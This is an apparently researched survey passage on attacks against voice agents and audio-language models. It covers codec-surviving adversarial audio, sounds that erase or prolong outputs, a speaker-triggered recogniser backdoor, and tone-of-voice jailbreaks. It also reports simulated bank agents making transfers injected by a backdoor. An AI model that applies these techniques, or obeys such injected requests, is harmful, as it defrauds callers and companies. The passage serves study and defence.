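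The results suggest the approximation was only partly accurate. In the network test, the best success rate was 37.2%, compared with 5.8% for the same synthetic speech without the change. Across the twelve combinations of models, the rate at the strongest setting ranged from 10 to 37%. The network may not have caused the whole drop from 93.6%, since the researchers also swapped the models they practised on with the ones they attacked.

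The researchers tested this attack over the internet, not a phone line, although they call it an attack "over telephony network". They compressed the audio with Opus, sent it from a distant data centre to a server at their university, and set the decoder to simulate 2% packet loss. They argue that the results also apply to phone calls because Opus is similar in quality to EVS. That is reasonable for a mobile call that uses EVS from end to end, but not for a call that passes through G.711 and loses everything above 4 kHz.

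### Compression as a defence

A codec saves space by discarding detail that people don't hear. Attackers try to hide their changes in that detail, so compressing and restoring a recording should remove the attack and keep the speech. In *Codec-Robust Attacks on Audio LLMs*, Roh, Monteuuis and colleagues (2026) trace this idea to Andronic and colleagues, who showed in 2020 that conversion to MP3 removed adversarial changes, and to WaveGuard, a 2021 detector that rebuilds a recording and flags it if the transcript changes. They also note that when Sadasivan and colleagues passed their noises through EnCodec, a neural codec from Meta, the attack almost always failed.

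Neural codecs round sound vectors to codebook entries, as models with discrete tokens do. Most use several codebooks in a row, each of which rounds what the previous one left over. Take the number 6.3, with a first codebook of multiples of 5 and a second of whole numbers. The first gives 5 and leaves 1.3, the second gives 1, and the result is 6. If an attacker changes 6.3 to 6.4, the result is still 6 and the change disappears, but changing it to 6.6 gives 7, so the codec turns a change of 0.3 into a change of 1. Adding codebooks preserves speech better but also preserves smaller changes by the attacker.

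In *Attack-Dependent Robustness of Neural Audio Codecs for Adversarial ASR*, Prescott, Lertpetchpun and Narayanan (2026) measured how much compression protects a small version of the Whisper recogniser. They altered speech to cause as many errors as possible, rather than to produce a chosen phrase. Whisper got 5% of words wrong in clean speech and 38.5% in altered speech. Compressing the altered speech with Opus or MP3 reduced the error rate to 19–20%, and three neural codecs reduced it to 9–11%.

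This test was not a fair measure of Opus as a phone codec. The researchers requested 4.5 kbit/s to match the neural codecs, but *Definition of the Opus Audio Codec* (Valin, Vos and Terriberry, 2012) gives 6 kbit/s as the minimum. At such a low rate, the compression itself causes errors. On a second recogniser, wav2vec 2.0, the attack alone caused a 10% error rate, and Opus raised it to 17%.

In those tests the attacker didn't know about the codec. Prescott and colleagues then gave the attacker full knowledge of it. The codec's rounding hides the direction in which to change the sound, the same problem that AudioHijack faced with discrete tokens. Their first method ignored the rounding when calculating that direction, and against it the defence looked almost perfect. Even with a limit on the change five times as high as before, Whisper's error rate was only about 7% behind a neural codec,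 compared with 77% without one.

A moderate number of codebooks looked like the best setting in the earlier tests because the attack was poor. The researchers found that its calculations had barely moved toward their goal. A second method weighted the codebook entries by distance, much as AudioHijack does, and gradually sharpened the weights during the search. It caused substantially more errors for codecs with few or a moderate number of codebooks, and the moderate setting lost most of its advantage.

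The researchers did not tune the second method for each codec, so a determined attacker could probably do better. They also did not test whether an attacker could get a chosen phrase through, which is harder than causing errors. Still, a defence that works only against attackers who don't know about it is a weak reason to trust a phone call, because phone codec specifications are public.

### CodecAttack

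CodecAttack, which Roh and colleagues published in May 2026, changes how the codec EnCodec represents a sound internally instead of changing the waveform directly. EnCodec represents each second of sound as 75 vectors of 128 numbers, and the attack adjusts those numbers before turning them back into sound. The idea is that if one codec can express a change, other codecs will also tend to keep it.

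The attacker solves

minimise over δ: ℓ(f(C_b(D(z + δ))), y), with every number in δ between −ε and ε

z is EnCodec's description of the cover audio, before any rounding, and δ is the change made to it. D turns the description back into sound, C_b compresses and restores that sound with Opus at bit rate b, f is the audio-language model, and ℓ measures how far its answer is from the target y. The attacker uses EnCodec only to produce an ordinary audio file, so the target system doesn't have to contain EnCodec.

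For the first 300 of 1,000 steps, the attacker finds a sound that works without compression. The remaining steps alternate between compressing the sound with Opus, at a random rate between 16 and 128 kbit/s, and leaving it uncompressed. Using Opus from the beginning made the search unstable, because each compression adds noise to the calculation of how to change the sound. The later uncompressed steps preserve the progress made in the first 300 steps. When calculating each change, the program treats Opus as leaving the sound unaltered, the same shortcut that misled Prescott and colleagues with neural codecs. One recording takes about eight minutes on a data-centre graphics processor.

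In the main test, the cover audio was a routine spoken request to a bank's voice agent. A trial succeeded only if the attack made Qwen2-Audio output, word for word, a particular sentence, such as one that confirmed a transfer or disclosed a PIN. For comparison, Roh and colleagues ran an attack that changed the waveform directly, with the same two-stage training and the same amount of added noise. Each attack had 50 trials.

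| Opus bit rate (kbit/s) | CodecAttack | Waveform attack |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 10% | 2% |
| 24 | 44% | 18% |
| 32 | 50% | 16% |
| 64 | 80% | 24% |
| 96 | 86% | 22% |
| 128 | 88% | 26% |
| 192 | 88% | 26% |

CodecAttack succeeded 88% of the time without compression, and Opus at 128 kbit/s and above did not lower that rate. The rate dropped most sharply at 16 to 24 kbit/s.

Roh and colleagues conclude that the waveform attack fails because the codec removes it, but their figures only partly support this. At 192 kbit/s Opus alters speech very little, yet the waveform attack succeeded only 26% of the time, so it must have been weak before compression. When the bitrate dropped from 192 to 24 kbit/s, its success rate fell by less than a third, while CodecAttack's fell by half. The table shows that CodecAttack produces working sounds far more often, but it is much weaker evidence that those sounds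 survive compression better.

A separate test shows more clearly the effect of including Opus in CodecAttack's search. The researchers left Opus out and hid the target in music. The attack succeeded every time without compression but never at 32 kbit/s or below. With Opus in the search, it succeeded 60% of the time at 32 kbit/s. Changing EnCodec's description of a sound is therefore not enough by itself, and the attacker also has to include the expected compression in the search.

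The CodecAttack paper attributes the attack's survival to its frequencies. CodecAttack put 88.4% of the energy of its changes below 4 kHz, compared with 70.1% for the waveform attack. This was almost unavoidable, because EnCodec's decoder produces little sound above 4 kHz whatever numbers it receives. At 16 kbit/s, Opus reproduced changes below 400 Hz fairly accurately (a similarity of 0.76, where 1 is perfect) and changes above 4 kHz badly (about 0.3). Within a given frequency band, it reproduced both attacks' changes with similar accuracy.

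This should help the attack survive a narrowband call, which carries nothing above 4 kHz. However, about a third of the change's energy lay below 400 Hz, and a traditional phone line removes most sound below 300 Hz. G.711 also treats sound very differently from Opus, and an attack that survives one codec may not survive another. The same banking recordings worked 74 to 90% of the time after MP3 compression at 64 kbit/s and above, but at most 2% after AAC-LC, a codec common in streaming. A newer model, Qwen2.5-Omni, was easier to attack through AAC-LC, with a success rate of 54 to 66%.

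Roh and colleagues list G.711 among the codecs that may lie between an attacker and a voice agent, but they tested only Opus, MP3 and AAC-LC. All the tests used audio files rather than live calls, which would add lost packets, automatic gain control and perhaps a second codec.

The headline results come from bit rates of 64 kbit/s and above, well over the 16 to 40 kbit/s that the IETF recommends for wideband and full-band speech. The results at lower bit rates are more relevant to calls. Across the three models in the banking test, attacks succeeded 2 to 36% of the time at 16 kbit/s and 14 to 62% of the time at 32 kbit/s. These success rates would still worry a bank, since a caller can hang up and try again.

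An attacker needs access to the internals of the model that answers the call. Recordings made for one of the three models did not work on the other two, so the attack as published doesn't threaten an agent built on a closed model. The attack's success also depends on the cover audio. In a test that imitated a job interview, Qwen2.5-Omni gave the verdict the attacker wanted 84% of the time when the candidate spoke English and 21% when the candidate spoke Mandarin.

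Roh and colleagues accept that the added sound is audible, not hidden as AudioHijack's echo is, and present this as a trade-off for surviving a codec. The signal-to-noise ratio in the banking test was about 5.8 decibels, so the added sound had roughly half the amplitude of the speech. The audio scored 1.7 on a standard estimate of speech quality, on which a perfect copy scores about 4.6, but the words stayed intelligible. Changing the audio less raised the quality score to 2.6 but reduced the attack's success rate on uncompressed audio from 88% to 58% for Qwen2-Audio, and to 6% for the most resistant model.

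Audible noise would reveal the attack in a meeting or a published recording. On a call to an automated agent, the attacker is the caller and nobody else may be listening. The attacker can therefore make the change even louder, which raised the success rate on Qwen2-Audio at 16 kbit/s from 10% to 36%. A person who later reviewed the call would hear what sounded like a customer asking for a balance over a bad connection.

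## How noise becomes words, and why the transcript differs from the call

A speech recogniser can write words that nobody spoke and no attacker hid in the sound. Some widely used recognisers produce short, fluent sentences when given music, a humming fridge or near silence. Attackers can exploit the same weakness to stop a recogniser from transcribing speech, or to keep an audio-language model generating long after it should have stopped. In each case, the transcript or the agent's behaviour does not match what a person would hear on a recording of the call.

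### Why a recogniser struggles to write nothing

In Whisper, OpenAI's open recogniser, a part called the decoder writes the transcript one token at a time. Raina, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Muting Whisper*, give the quantity that the decoder computes at step m:

P(y_m = y | x, y₁, …, y_{m−1})

This is the probability that the next token is y, given the sound x and the tokens already written. The software usually takes the most probable token and stops when that token is the end-of-transcript marker. The decoder writes nothing only if it ranks that marker highest at the first step.

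Zolkepli (2026) says in *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* that Whisper is bad at leaving the transcript empty when a clip contains no speech. Its decoder is a language model, and when the sound contains little evidence of words, the decoder's probabilities mostly reflect which text is common. Suppose it hears a clip of humming and gives a probability of 0.3 to the marker that ends the transcript and 0.4 to "thank". The software writes "thank", and "you" is then almost certain to follow.

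The text that Whisper commonly invents comes partly from video captions. In *Investigation of Whisper ASR Hallucinations Induced by Non-Speech Audio*, Barański, Jasiński and colleagues (2025) ran Whisper large-v3 on 301,317 sound files without speech and got words from 40.3% of them. "Thank you" made up 25% of these invented transcripts and "thanks for watching" another 10%. Some were credits for a group of volunteer subtitlers. The text depended only loosely on the sound. When the researchers cut or extended 200 recordings, Whisper invented words for 52% of the one-second versions, 12% of the ten-second versions and 62% of the thirty-second versions, and the words often differed between versions of the same recording.

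### How often it happens

Zolkepli tested several versions of Whisper on 1,810 clips without speech. One version was a Malay model whose developers had added non-speech audio to its training to stop it from inventing text. The last row of the table gives results for a separate set of 6,267 clips in which a synthetic voice actually says one of the stock phrases.

| Test | large-v3 | large-v3-turbo | Malay version of turbo |
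|---|---|---|---|
| Words written for room noise (42 clips) | 61.9% | 59.5% | 16.7% |
| Words written for music (600 clips) | 97.0% | 96.7% | 31.0% |
| Words written for other sounds (1,168 clips) | 89.9% | 80.7% | 9.3% |
| Spoken stock phrases transcribed correctly | 69.8% | 68.0% | 41.1% |

The Malay version invented much less text, but it also missed more than half of the spoken phrases. Its developers had trained it to write less in general, without training it to distinguish speech from noise. Zolkepli therefore trained large-v3 on both noise paired with an empty transcript and the stock phrases spoken aloud. The best resulting model wrote words for only one of the 42 room-noise clips and transcribed 82.7% of the spoken phrases. It still wrote words for 48% of a harder set of real recordings, and its average error rate across 58 languages rose.

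These rates depend heavily on the method. *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (2026) counts any text at all as an error, since the correct transcript is empty. By that standard, OpenAI's models failed on all 1,810 of Zolkepli's clips, sometimes by writing only a full stop. Settings probably explain part of the gap between the two studies' rates, 40% and 90%. Barański and colleagues left most of Whisper's settings at their defaults, which include checks meant to discard doubtful text. Zolkepli notes that vLLM, a program companies use to run models, offers none of the main checks.

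The rates are also far lower on recordings that are mostly speech. Zolkepli searched the transcripts of 8,000 clips from each of several collections for words written where a voice detector found no speech, or for long runs of a repeated token. At least one of these appeared in 54.7% of clips from YouTube, 2.9% from meetings recorded with distant microphones and 0.4% from companies' conference calls. The rate for customers' calls to voice agents is probably between the last two, because callers go quiet while they look for a card or talk to someone else in the room.

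According to Zolkepli's summary, *Careless Whisper*, a 2024 study by Koenecke and colleagues, also found that Whisper invented more text for people who paused longer, and speakers with aphasia, a language disorder, pause more. The study ran more than 13,000 clips from interviews about aphasia through the version of Whisper then available. About 1% of the transcripts contained whole phrases or sentences that nobody had said, and 38% of those were harmful, for example because they described violence.

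Running a good voice detector before the recogniser prevents most of these errors. Barański and colleagues added noises to correctly transcribed speech and found signs of invented text in 21.3% of the results. A detector called Silero reduced this to 0.2% by removing the stretches without speech. The older detector from the WebRTC project reduced it only to 12.5%, and a noise-reduction model did not help.

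An attacker can't choose which words the transcriber invents, so invented words are of limited use in an attack. Someone who plays music down the line may get "thanks for watching" into the transcript, but not a request to transfer money. Invented words can still do damage by accident when a short word is enough. An agent that has just asked a caller to confirm a payment could treat an invented "okay" as consent. "Okay" made up 0.9% of the invented transcripts that Barański and colleagues collected, and Whisper wrote it for roughly one in 260 of their files.

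### Attacks on the end marker

Raina and colleagues turned the weakness around. They searched for a short sound a that makes the end marker the most probable first token, whatever speech follows it:

maximise over a: ∏ⱼ P(y₁ = end marker | a followed by xⱼ)

The product runs over many speech recordings xⱼ. The resulting sound lasts 0.64 seconds, and its amplitude stays below a fiftieth of the maximum. The researchers made one for each of eight versions of Whisper, using that version's internals. Adding the sound to the start of audiobook recordings that the search had not used produced an empty transcript 97.8 to 99.7% of the time. Random noise of the same length had no effect. Most of the recordings that still produced a transcript were long, and their transcripts lost more than 40% of the words. The sound spreads its energy evenly over all frequencies, so a listener would probably take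 it for a burst of static.

An attacker near a caller could use such a sound to erase an objection, and a caller could use it to keep a threat out of an automated transcript. But Raina and colleagues tested only digital files, and a voice agent's own software may cut off part of the sound. The example agent in OpenAI's *Transcribing User Audio with a Separate Realtime Request* (2025) keeps 0.3 seconds of audio from before its detector finds speech. Unless the detector mistook the static for speech, more than half of it would never reach the model.

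The opposite attack makes the end marker unlikely, so the model keeps generating. If the chance of stopping is the same at every step, p, the expected length of the answer is 1/p tokens. Lowering p from 1/200 to 1/1,000 makes the average answer five times as long. Cheng, Xiang and colleagues tested this attack on three open end-to-end models in *Never Stop Speaking* (2026). They altered recordings of speech to lower the end marker's score, particularly late in the answer, where a model is most likely to stop. Other terms in the search kept the answer's meaning intact.

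An attack counted as successful if the answer reached the researchers' limit of 1,024 tokens. This happened with 83 to 87% of attacks and never with unaltered speech, and the average length rose from about 200 tokens to more than 900. The answers still made sense, but had long silences between or after the words. A caller would hear a normal reply, and then the agent would seem to hang while the company paid for computing and an occupied line. A developer can limit the damage by capping the length of answers, as the researchers did.

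The attack requires access to the model's internals and a separate search for each recording. Altered recordings worked only 7 to 13% of the time on models other than the one they were made for, and MP3 compression weakened them. A traditional phone line would probably stop them altogether, because its G.711 encoding rounds the audio samples. Cheng and colleagues limited the change to 0.0001, presumably on the usual scale where the maximum amplitude is 1, and G.711 rounding can shift a sample of 0.1 by up to thirty times that amount. An attacker could allow a larger change, but the researchers did not test whether it would survive a call.

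### Sound too low to hear

Noise can also make a model give wrong answers without stopping it from answering. In *From Inaudible Inputs to Model Failures*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), who are not the DolphinAttack team, used tones from 5 to 20 Hz, below the range of human hearing. They used the open model Qwen2.5-Omni to build one fixed pattern of these tones, then added it to the input of six audio-language models, including GPT-audio-mini and Gemini 3.5 Flash.

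The largest fall was in StepAudio2 Mini's accuracy at naming the emotion in 100 acted recordings, which dropped from 75% without the low tones to 8% with them. Accuracy at answering questions about speech, music and other sounds fell by 11 to 15 percentage points, depending on the model. Random noise with the same energy reduced accuracy on these questions by about as much, and the difference was not statistically significant. Unlike the random noise, the low tones are barely noticeable to people. On a scale from 1 (imperceptible) to 7, 112 listeners gave the altered recordings an average of 1.33 and the clean ones 1.17.

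That rating may reflect the equipment as much as the listeners' hearing. They used ordinary headphones and loudspeakers, which reproduce 5 to 20 Hz poorly, so some of them may have received hardly any of the added sound. An attacker would likewise need a special source, such as a rotary subwoofer. Zhang and colleagues added the tones digitally and never played them through the air. They gave the strength as 4, without a unit. If the maximum amplitude is 1, as is common for these models, no recording could hold the combined sound without severe distortion. If it is 32,768, the other common scale, the noise would be far too faint to explain the results.

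The attack uses tones no higher than 20 Hz, and a traditional phone line carries almost nothing below about 300 Hz, so the tones themselves should not reach an agent at the other end. An extremely strong rumble might overload the caller's microphone and distort the speech, and the line would carry that distortion, but nobody has tested this. Web calls have no fixed cut-off at 300 Hz, so the outcome depends on the microphone and the calling software, many of which also filter out very low frequencies.

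The researchers propose a defence that checks how a recording's energy is spread across frequencies. If too much of it is at low frequencies, the agent asks the user to repeat the request. The model then receives both recordings and is told to use only what is clear and consistent in the two. Average accuracy under attack rose from 28.5% to 46.1% when the second recording was clean, and by less when it was not. The detector raised many false alarms on unfamiliar material. When the researchers trained it on audiobooks and tested it on the acted emotional speech, about 40% of the recordings it flagged were clean. Asking a caller to repeat something is at least normal on the phone, and it would also help against other brief disturbances.

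### A recogniser that rewrites one person's words

All of these attacks need an unusual sound during the call. *You Are the Trigger* (Krčo, Dodd and colleagues, October 2026) describes one that does not. The attacker, who might be a malicious insider or the supplier of a customised model, tampers with the recogniser before a company installs it. This plants a backdoor, a hidden rule that makes the model misbehave under one condition, in this case when a particular person is speaking.

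The attacker first trains the recogniser to identify speakers while it transcribes, using the combined error

L = L_transcript + 0.3 · L_speaker

In the second step, the attacker continues training the recogniser on the target's voice with false transcripts and on other voices with correct ones. Two minutes of real recordings of the target and 18 minutes of cloned speech were enough. The recogniser's internal vectors contain information about the speaker's identity that the transcript leaves out, and the backdoor uses this information to change the text.

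The main target was the actor Judi Dench. A backdoored version of Whisper replaced her words with a fixed phrase in 90.2% of unseen recordings, and a backdoored version of Parakeet, NVIDIA's speech recogniser, did so in 97.0%. The attack on Whisper worked less well when it targeted four other actors, succeeding 50 to 68% of the time. Speakers who were not the target triggered the phrase in at most 1.7% of recordings in the main test, though the rate reached 10.9% among the voices most similar to one of the other targets.

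Limiting the audio to the telephone band reduced the success rate for Dench to 53.2%. This is an average over three backdoored models that Krčo and colleagues trained with different random seeds, and the standard deviation was 49 points. Three percentages can only have that mean and spread if one model almost never reacted to the telephone version, one reacted about 60% of the time and one nearly always did. An attacker could test several models and deliver one that nearly always reacts.

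A fixed phrase would soon attract attention. The researchers also trained Whisper to add or remove "not" in the target's sentences, which worked 35% of the time. This training made the recogniser less accurate for everyone, raising its error rate on one standard test from 6.7% to 19.7%, so a buyer who checked its accuracy would have good reason to reject it.

In another version, the backdoor kept the target's words and appended a request for a $5,000 bank transfer. Whisper inserted the request in 93.2% of the target's recordings. The researchers then gave successful transcripts to four language models acting as agents in a simulated bank. The agents made the transfer in 48% to 82% of cases, depending on the model. Nothing obvious marked the request as suspicious, because it arrived as part of the user's own message.

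Further training on ordinary speech removed the backdoor from Whisper almost completely, even without recordings of the target. This defense was less reliable on Qwen2.5-Omni, an end-to-end model. Training it on one collection of speeches lowered the attack's average success rate only from 46.5% to 32.5%. The threat is therefore greatest for companies that install a model from an untrusted source and use it unchanged. A recording of the call would expose the fraud, since it contains what the target really said.

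### One call through a cascaded agent

A clinic's voice agent might be a cascade. The clinic records the sound as it arrives from the phone line, and its software then suppresses noise, cuts out stretches without speech and passes the rest to the recogniser. A filter deletes known stock phrases from the resulting text before it reaches the language model. Barański and colleagues built such a filter and left everyday expressions such as "thank you" off its list because callers do say them.

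In an invented call, a caller asks to move an appointment, and the agent offers seven in the morning. The table shows five moments from the call, including two attacks.

| What the caller hears | Recording of the line | Audio after filtering | Recogniser's text | What the model receives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Their own request, over kitchen noise | The request and the noise, in the telephone band | The request, with less noise | The request | The request |
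| Dishes clattering while they check a calendar | Clattering | Two seconds of clattering that the detector took for speech | "Okay" | "Okay" |
| Music at the end of a video | Music | A few seconds of music | "Thanks for watching" | Nothing |
| Nothing, while a hidden loudspeaker plays an ultrasonic command | A voice asking to cancel all appointments | The same voice | The request to cancel | The request to cancel |
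| A short hiss, then their own voice refusing the early slot | The hiss and the refusal | The hiss and the refusal | Nothing | Nothing |

In the text the model received, the caller would appear to accept the early appointment, then cancel everything, without ever objecting. An employee who listened to the recording would hear the refusal and an unexplained voice, but no "okay". The employee would still need the recogniser's text to find out why the agent booked the slot, and the arrival time of each piece of text to connect it with the clattering.

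What a company's record of a call shows also depends on where in the system it was made. If the clinic kept only the filtered audio, the long pauses would be gone, and the clattering might seem to follow the agent's question immediately. If it kept only the text after the last filter, nobody could tell that the recogniser had been inventing phrases throughout the call. Even the recording of the line doesn't contain the ultrasound itself.

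### What the log of an end-to-end agent leaves out

In a cascade, the final text is at least an exact record of what the language model received. In an end-to-end agent, any transcript in the log comes from an additional step. OpenAI's *Realtime*, the company's technical reference for live voice agents, explains that a separate recogniser transcribes the user's audio. This recogniser runs independently of the model, and its transcript can arrive after the model has begun to answer. The transcript may also differ from the model's interpretation, and OpenAI tells developers to treat it as "a rough guide".

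OpenAI's 2025 guide gives an example from an insurance line, where the built-in transcript recorded an "otoo accident" but the agent correctly replied about an auto accident. Users of Google's equivalent have seen more misleading differences. In *Gemini Live API*, a thread on Google's developer forum, Sathurshanath describes saying "My wifi doesn't work". The agent responded to the wifi problem, but the transcript read "My wife isn't well". Others in the thread report similar errors with later versions, up to Gemini Live 3.8. One suspects that Google also uses separate processes for the transcript and the reply, but Google has not replied in the thread, so this is unconfirmed.

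The recogniser and the model may even come from different companies. In Royi's *Inaccurate Transcript Despite Correct Realtime Understanding*, a thread on the forum of the voice-agent platform LiveKit, a developer asked why the logs were partly gibberish. Someone replied that the model works on the audio directly, and suggested adding a recogniser from the company Deepgram to produce a better log. That log might record the caller's words more accurately, but it still wouldn't show how the model interpreted the call.

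In these examples the agent was right and the log was wrong, but during an attack it could be the other way round. Adversarial audio that fools one recogniser often fails on another, so a sound that makes the agent send an email might appear in the log as an ordinary request. The logging recogniser can also invent a "thank you" that the agent never responded to. An investigator with only the transcript can't distinguish these cases from an agent that misbehaved for no outside reason.

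Errors in the transcript can also cause actions. OpenAI warns that they spread through a system when transcripts trigger tool calls or feed other components. Those components include the backend of some GPT-Live agents.

The guide's remedy is to send the audio to the voice model a second time, with instructions to write down exactly what the user said. This costs three to five times as much as the built-in transcript if the model receives only the latest turn, and 16 to 22 times as much if it receives the whole conversation. The new transcript should be closer to the model's interpretation than the built-in one, but it comes from a separate request and doesn't record how the model interpreted the audio the first time. An AudioHijack recording works whatever the user asks, so it might disrupt the transcription request as well.

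A model can also respond to speech that the detector missed. If a caller seems silent for too long, OpenAI's software can pass the supposedly empty audio to the model and ask for a response. According to OpenAI's reference, this audio may contain speech, and the model may answer it. A log based on the detector would still show the caller as silent.

Developers can retrieve the user's audio from OpenAI in the form it took after noise cancellation and voice detection. This is the closest available record of what the model received, but they have to request it for each part of the conversation. A company that stores only text will not have this audio when a customer disputes what happened on a call.

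## Tone of voice and cloned voices as means of attack

An end-to-end agent receives the caller's tone of voice, which even an accurate transcript leaves out. Several teams have tested whether a panicked, angry or commanding tone makes a model comply with a request it would refuse in a neutral voice. Their results range from almost no effect to nearly ten times as many successes. Voice cloning lets an attacker choose the speaker as well as the tone. Some agents also speak in a cloned voice, and a caller might be able to change how they sound.

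### Which agents receive the tone

The language model in a cascaded agent receives the same text whether the caller whispered or screamed, as long as the recogniser got the words right. Delivery can still have a small effect, because very fast speech causes recognition errors and a long pause can end the caller's turn early. A module that labels emotion gives the model more information about delivery, though perhaps only as a single word such as "distressed".

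In an end-to-end agent, the encoder puts pitch and pace into the same vectors as the words. Companies that run these agents are therefore the most exposed, though the degree of exposure depends on the model. In Billa's tests, Qwen2-Audio relied much more than Ultravox on pitch and loudness to recognise emotion.

The attacker in these studies is normally the caller. The request is audible and in plain words, so anyone listening would understand it.

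### PJ-Break: the same words in six deliveries

In *Prosody-driven Jailbreaks in Audio LLMs*, Qian and Li (2026) present PJ-Break, an attack that keeps the words of a request fixed and changes the delivery. They took 100 harmful requests from public test collections and used Microsoft's Azure synthesiser to speak each one in six ways. They set all the recordings to the same loudness and discarded five requests, three of them because a transcript of the audio no longer matched the text. For the remaining 95, they counted an attempt as successful if at least two of three automatic judges rated the answer harmful and the answer had more than 50 tokens of substance.

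| Delivery | Successes on Qwen2-Audio (of 95) | Words per minute | Pitch variance (neutral = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 4 | 150 | 1.0 |
| Panic | 38 | 185 | 2.4 |
| Anger | 35 | 175 | 1.8 |
| Fast | 32 | 235 | 1.1 |
| Commanding (different speaker) | 29 | 140 | 0.9 |
| Whisper | 28 | 120 | 0.4 |
| At least one of the six | 44 | | |

Neither speed nor pitch explains these results. Panicked speech was faster and more varied in pitch than neutral speech, while whispering was slower and flatter, yet both worked at least seven times as often as neutral speech. Qian and Li suggest that safety training contains little emotionally intense speech, so the model has not learned to refuse requests spoken this way. They also suggest that the model treats distress as a sign of an emergency and responds by helping. That would fit the high success rate for requests about self-harm (10 of 15, against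 4 of 14 for hate speech), but the groups are very small.

They also looked for a direction in Qwen2-Audio's internal activity that separates refusing from complying. Neutral speech scored +0.42 along this direction and panicked speech scored −0.31. Delivery seems to affect the model's tendency to refuse, but the scores fit either explanation.

The different deliveries mostly worked on the same requests. Of the 95 requests, 44 worked in at least one of the six deliveries, whereas about 84 would have if the deliveries' successes had been independent. The panicked delivery alone worked on 38 of the 40 requests that succeeded in any of the five deliveries with the same speaker, so an attacker would gain little by trying the others.

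On GPT-4o, 15 of the 95 requests (16%) worked in at least one delivery, compared with about 2% for a single neutral attempt. This comparison favors the attack, which had six attempts at each request. Qian and Li also recorded three people reading 20 of the requests. Qwen2-Audio complied with 25 of 60 panicked recordings and 19 of 60 commanding ones, so the effect does not depend entirely on synthetic speech. However, the published results include no neutral recordings by the same people.

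The female voice used for the other deliveries could not go low enough for the commanding one, which used a male voice instead, so the commanding result mixes the effects of tone and speaker. The main recordings came from one synthesiser and were mostly in English, and the models date from 2024 or earlier.

### Emotional words or emotional sound?

To separate the effect of wording from that of delivery, Qian and Li added urgent, angry or authoritative phrases to the requests and had the synthesiser read them flatly. This worked for 11 of the 95 requests on Qwen2-Audio. Neutral wording with emotional delivery worked for 44, and making the wording emotional too raised this to 48, which was not a significant improvement.

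The figure of 44 matches the total for all six deliveries, so it appears to allow six attempts per request, while the neutral baseline of 4 allowed one. The single-delivery results are a safer guide. The five non-neutral deliveries scored between 28 and 38 with one attempt each, which still suggests that sound mattered far more than wording.

An earlier experiment on the same model, Qwen2-Audio, found that emotion had almost no effect. In *Investigating Safety Vulnerabilities of Large Audio-Language Models Under Speaker Emotional Variations*, Feng, Liu and colleagues (2025) synthesised 520 harmful requests in a neutral voice and in five emotions, each at three intensities, without changing the speaker. They kept an emotional recording only if at least three listeners agreed on its emotion and intensity. The model gave unsafe answers to 1.5% of the neutral requests, 1.2% of the angry ones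 and 1.5% of the fearful ones. In PJ-Break, an angry voice succeeded 37% of the time, more than thirty times the rate for angry requests in the earlier experiment.

The two teams used different synthesisers, requests and judges, and Feng and colleagues also gave the model a written instruction to respond to the speech. None of these differences obviously explains such a large gap. Qian and Li have not released their recordings, to prevent misuse, so other researchers can't easily check whether the Azure voices were unusual in some way. But they could apply PJ-Break's scoring to Feng and colleagues' recordings, which are public.

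Other models in the 2025 experiment did react to tone. MiniCPM-o 2.6 gave unsafe answers to 3.3% of neutral requests and 8% of angry ones, rising to 17% when the anger was intense. SALMONN 7B was most often unsafe when the speaker sounded neutral. Medium intensity was the most dangerous for only five of the ten models, although Feng and colleagues conclude that it often is. Qwen2-Audio was one of the five, but by a small margin, with 18 unsafe answers out of 520 at medium intensity, 12 at low and 13 at high.

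### StyleBreak and spoken stories

An attacker can change the words and the delivery together. *StyleBreak* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4 to rewrite harmful requests in an emotional style, for example by adding hesitations and expressions of fear. A synthesiser then spoke them with one of seven emotions, in a male or female voice from one of five age groups, which gives 70 combinations. The team trained a small neural network on 200 requests to predict which combination was likely to work for a given request, then tested it on 50 others. The table shows success rates within three attempts.

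| What the attack changed | Qwen2-Audio | Qwen2.5-Omni | MERaLiON | Ultravox |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (plain synthetic speech) | 10.0% | 0.0% | 4.0% | 4.0% |
| Wording | 15.3% | 7.0% | 20.5% | 5.4% |
| Wording and voice, picked at random | 17.2% | 9.6% | 35.1% | 14.8% |
| Wording and voice, picked for each request | 30.5% | 22.2% | 37.8% | 16.9% |

Adding an emotional voice to the new wording made little difference on Qwen2-Audio, the model where PJ-Break found a large effect. Matching the style to each request helped much more, but the choice of emotion affects both the wording and the voice, so the last row does not show which of them mattered.

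In separate tests with the original wording, an emotional voice raised success rates by 9.1 percentage points on average. Rewording was 3.9 times as effective as tone at avoiding refusals. Qian and Li reached the opposite conclusion about wording and sound. However, they only added short phrases to a request, whereas GPT-4 rewrote the whole sentence and could make its intent less obvious.

Ultravox was the model most sensitive to an emotional voice, which is surprising because Billa had found that it makes little use of pitch and loudness. Unusual speech might disrupt a model even if it cannot recognise the emotion in that speech. The scoring may also exaggerate the effect, since Li and colleagues note that Ultravox tended to say it could help without giving explicitly harmful content.

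In *Now You Hear Me*, Yu, Jin and colleagues (2026) hid harmful requests in stories with several nested layers, using an existing text jailbreak called DeepInception. A synthesiser read each story neutrally and in five styles, including an authoritative and a warm one. On GPT-4o Realtime, the stories worked 44% of the time as text, 48% when read neutrally and 58% in the best of the five styles. One of the paper's comparisons attributes the 58% to the authoritative style, but the detailed results list 54% for that style. Choosing the authoritative style in advance would therefore have raised the success rate by about 6 percentage points over a neutral reading. On Gemini 2.0 Flash, the stories already worked 84% of the time with a neutral voice, so tone could add little.

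Tone made little difference to requests made without a story. When Yu and colleagues gave the models 300 blunt requests, an urgent voice raised the success rate from 1.0% to 1.6% on GPT-4o Realtime and from 4.3% to 5.6% on Gemini, or about two and four extra successes respectively. Their highest rate for spoken attacks, 98% on Gemini, came from a method that combined special delivery with automatic rewriting of the request over 30 rounds. The same method reached 90% without the special delivery.

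Some spoken attacks failed for reasons unrelated to safety. Stories worked less well as attacks on Qwen2.5-Omni when spoken than when written, but only 13% of the failures were refusals. In the rest, the model stopped early, repeated itself or did both. A more capable model might finish those answers.

These experiments suggest that tone can strengthen an attack whose wording already works, but PJ-Break is the main evidence that tone alone can have much effect. Newer models may be more resistant. *RedVox* (Savoldi, Papi and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models with recordings of real people and with written requests accompanied by noise or silence. GPT-realtime-2 gave unsafe responses 1.1% of the time, compared with 10.9% for Qwen2-Audio. The study did not vary the delivery, so a panicked voice might still raise the newer model's rate. Developers publish little that would help settle this.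 Of the 38 speech models whose documentation Savoldi and colleagues reviewed, only 11 had a safety evaluation that named the languages tested.

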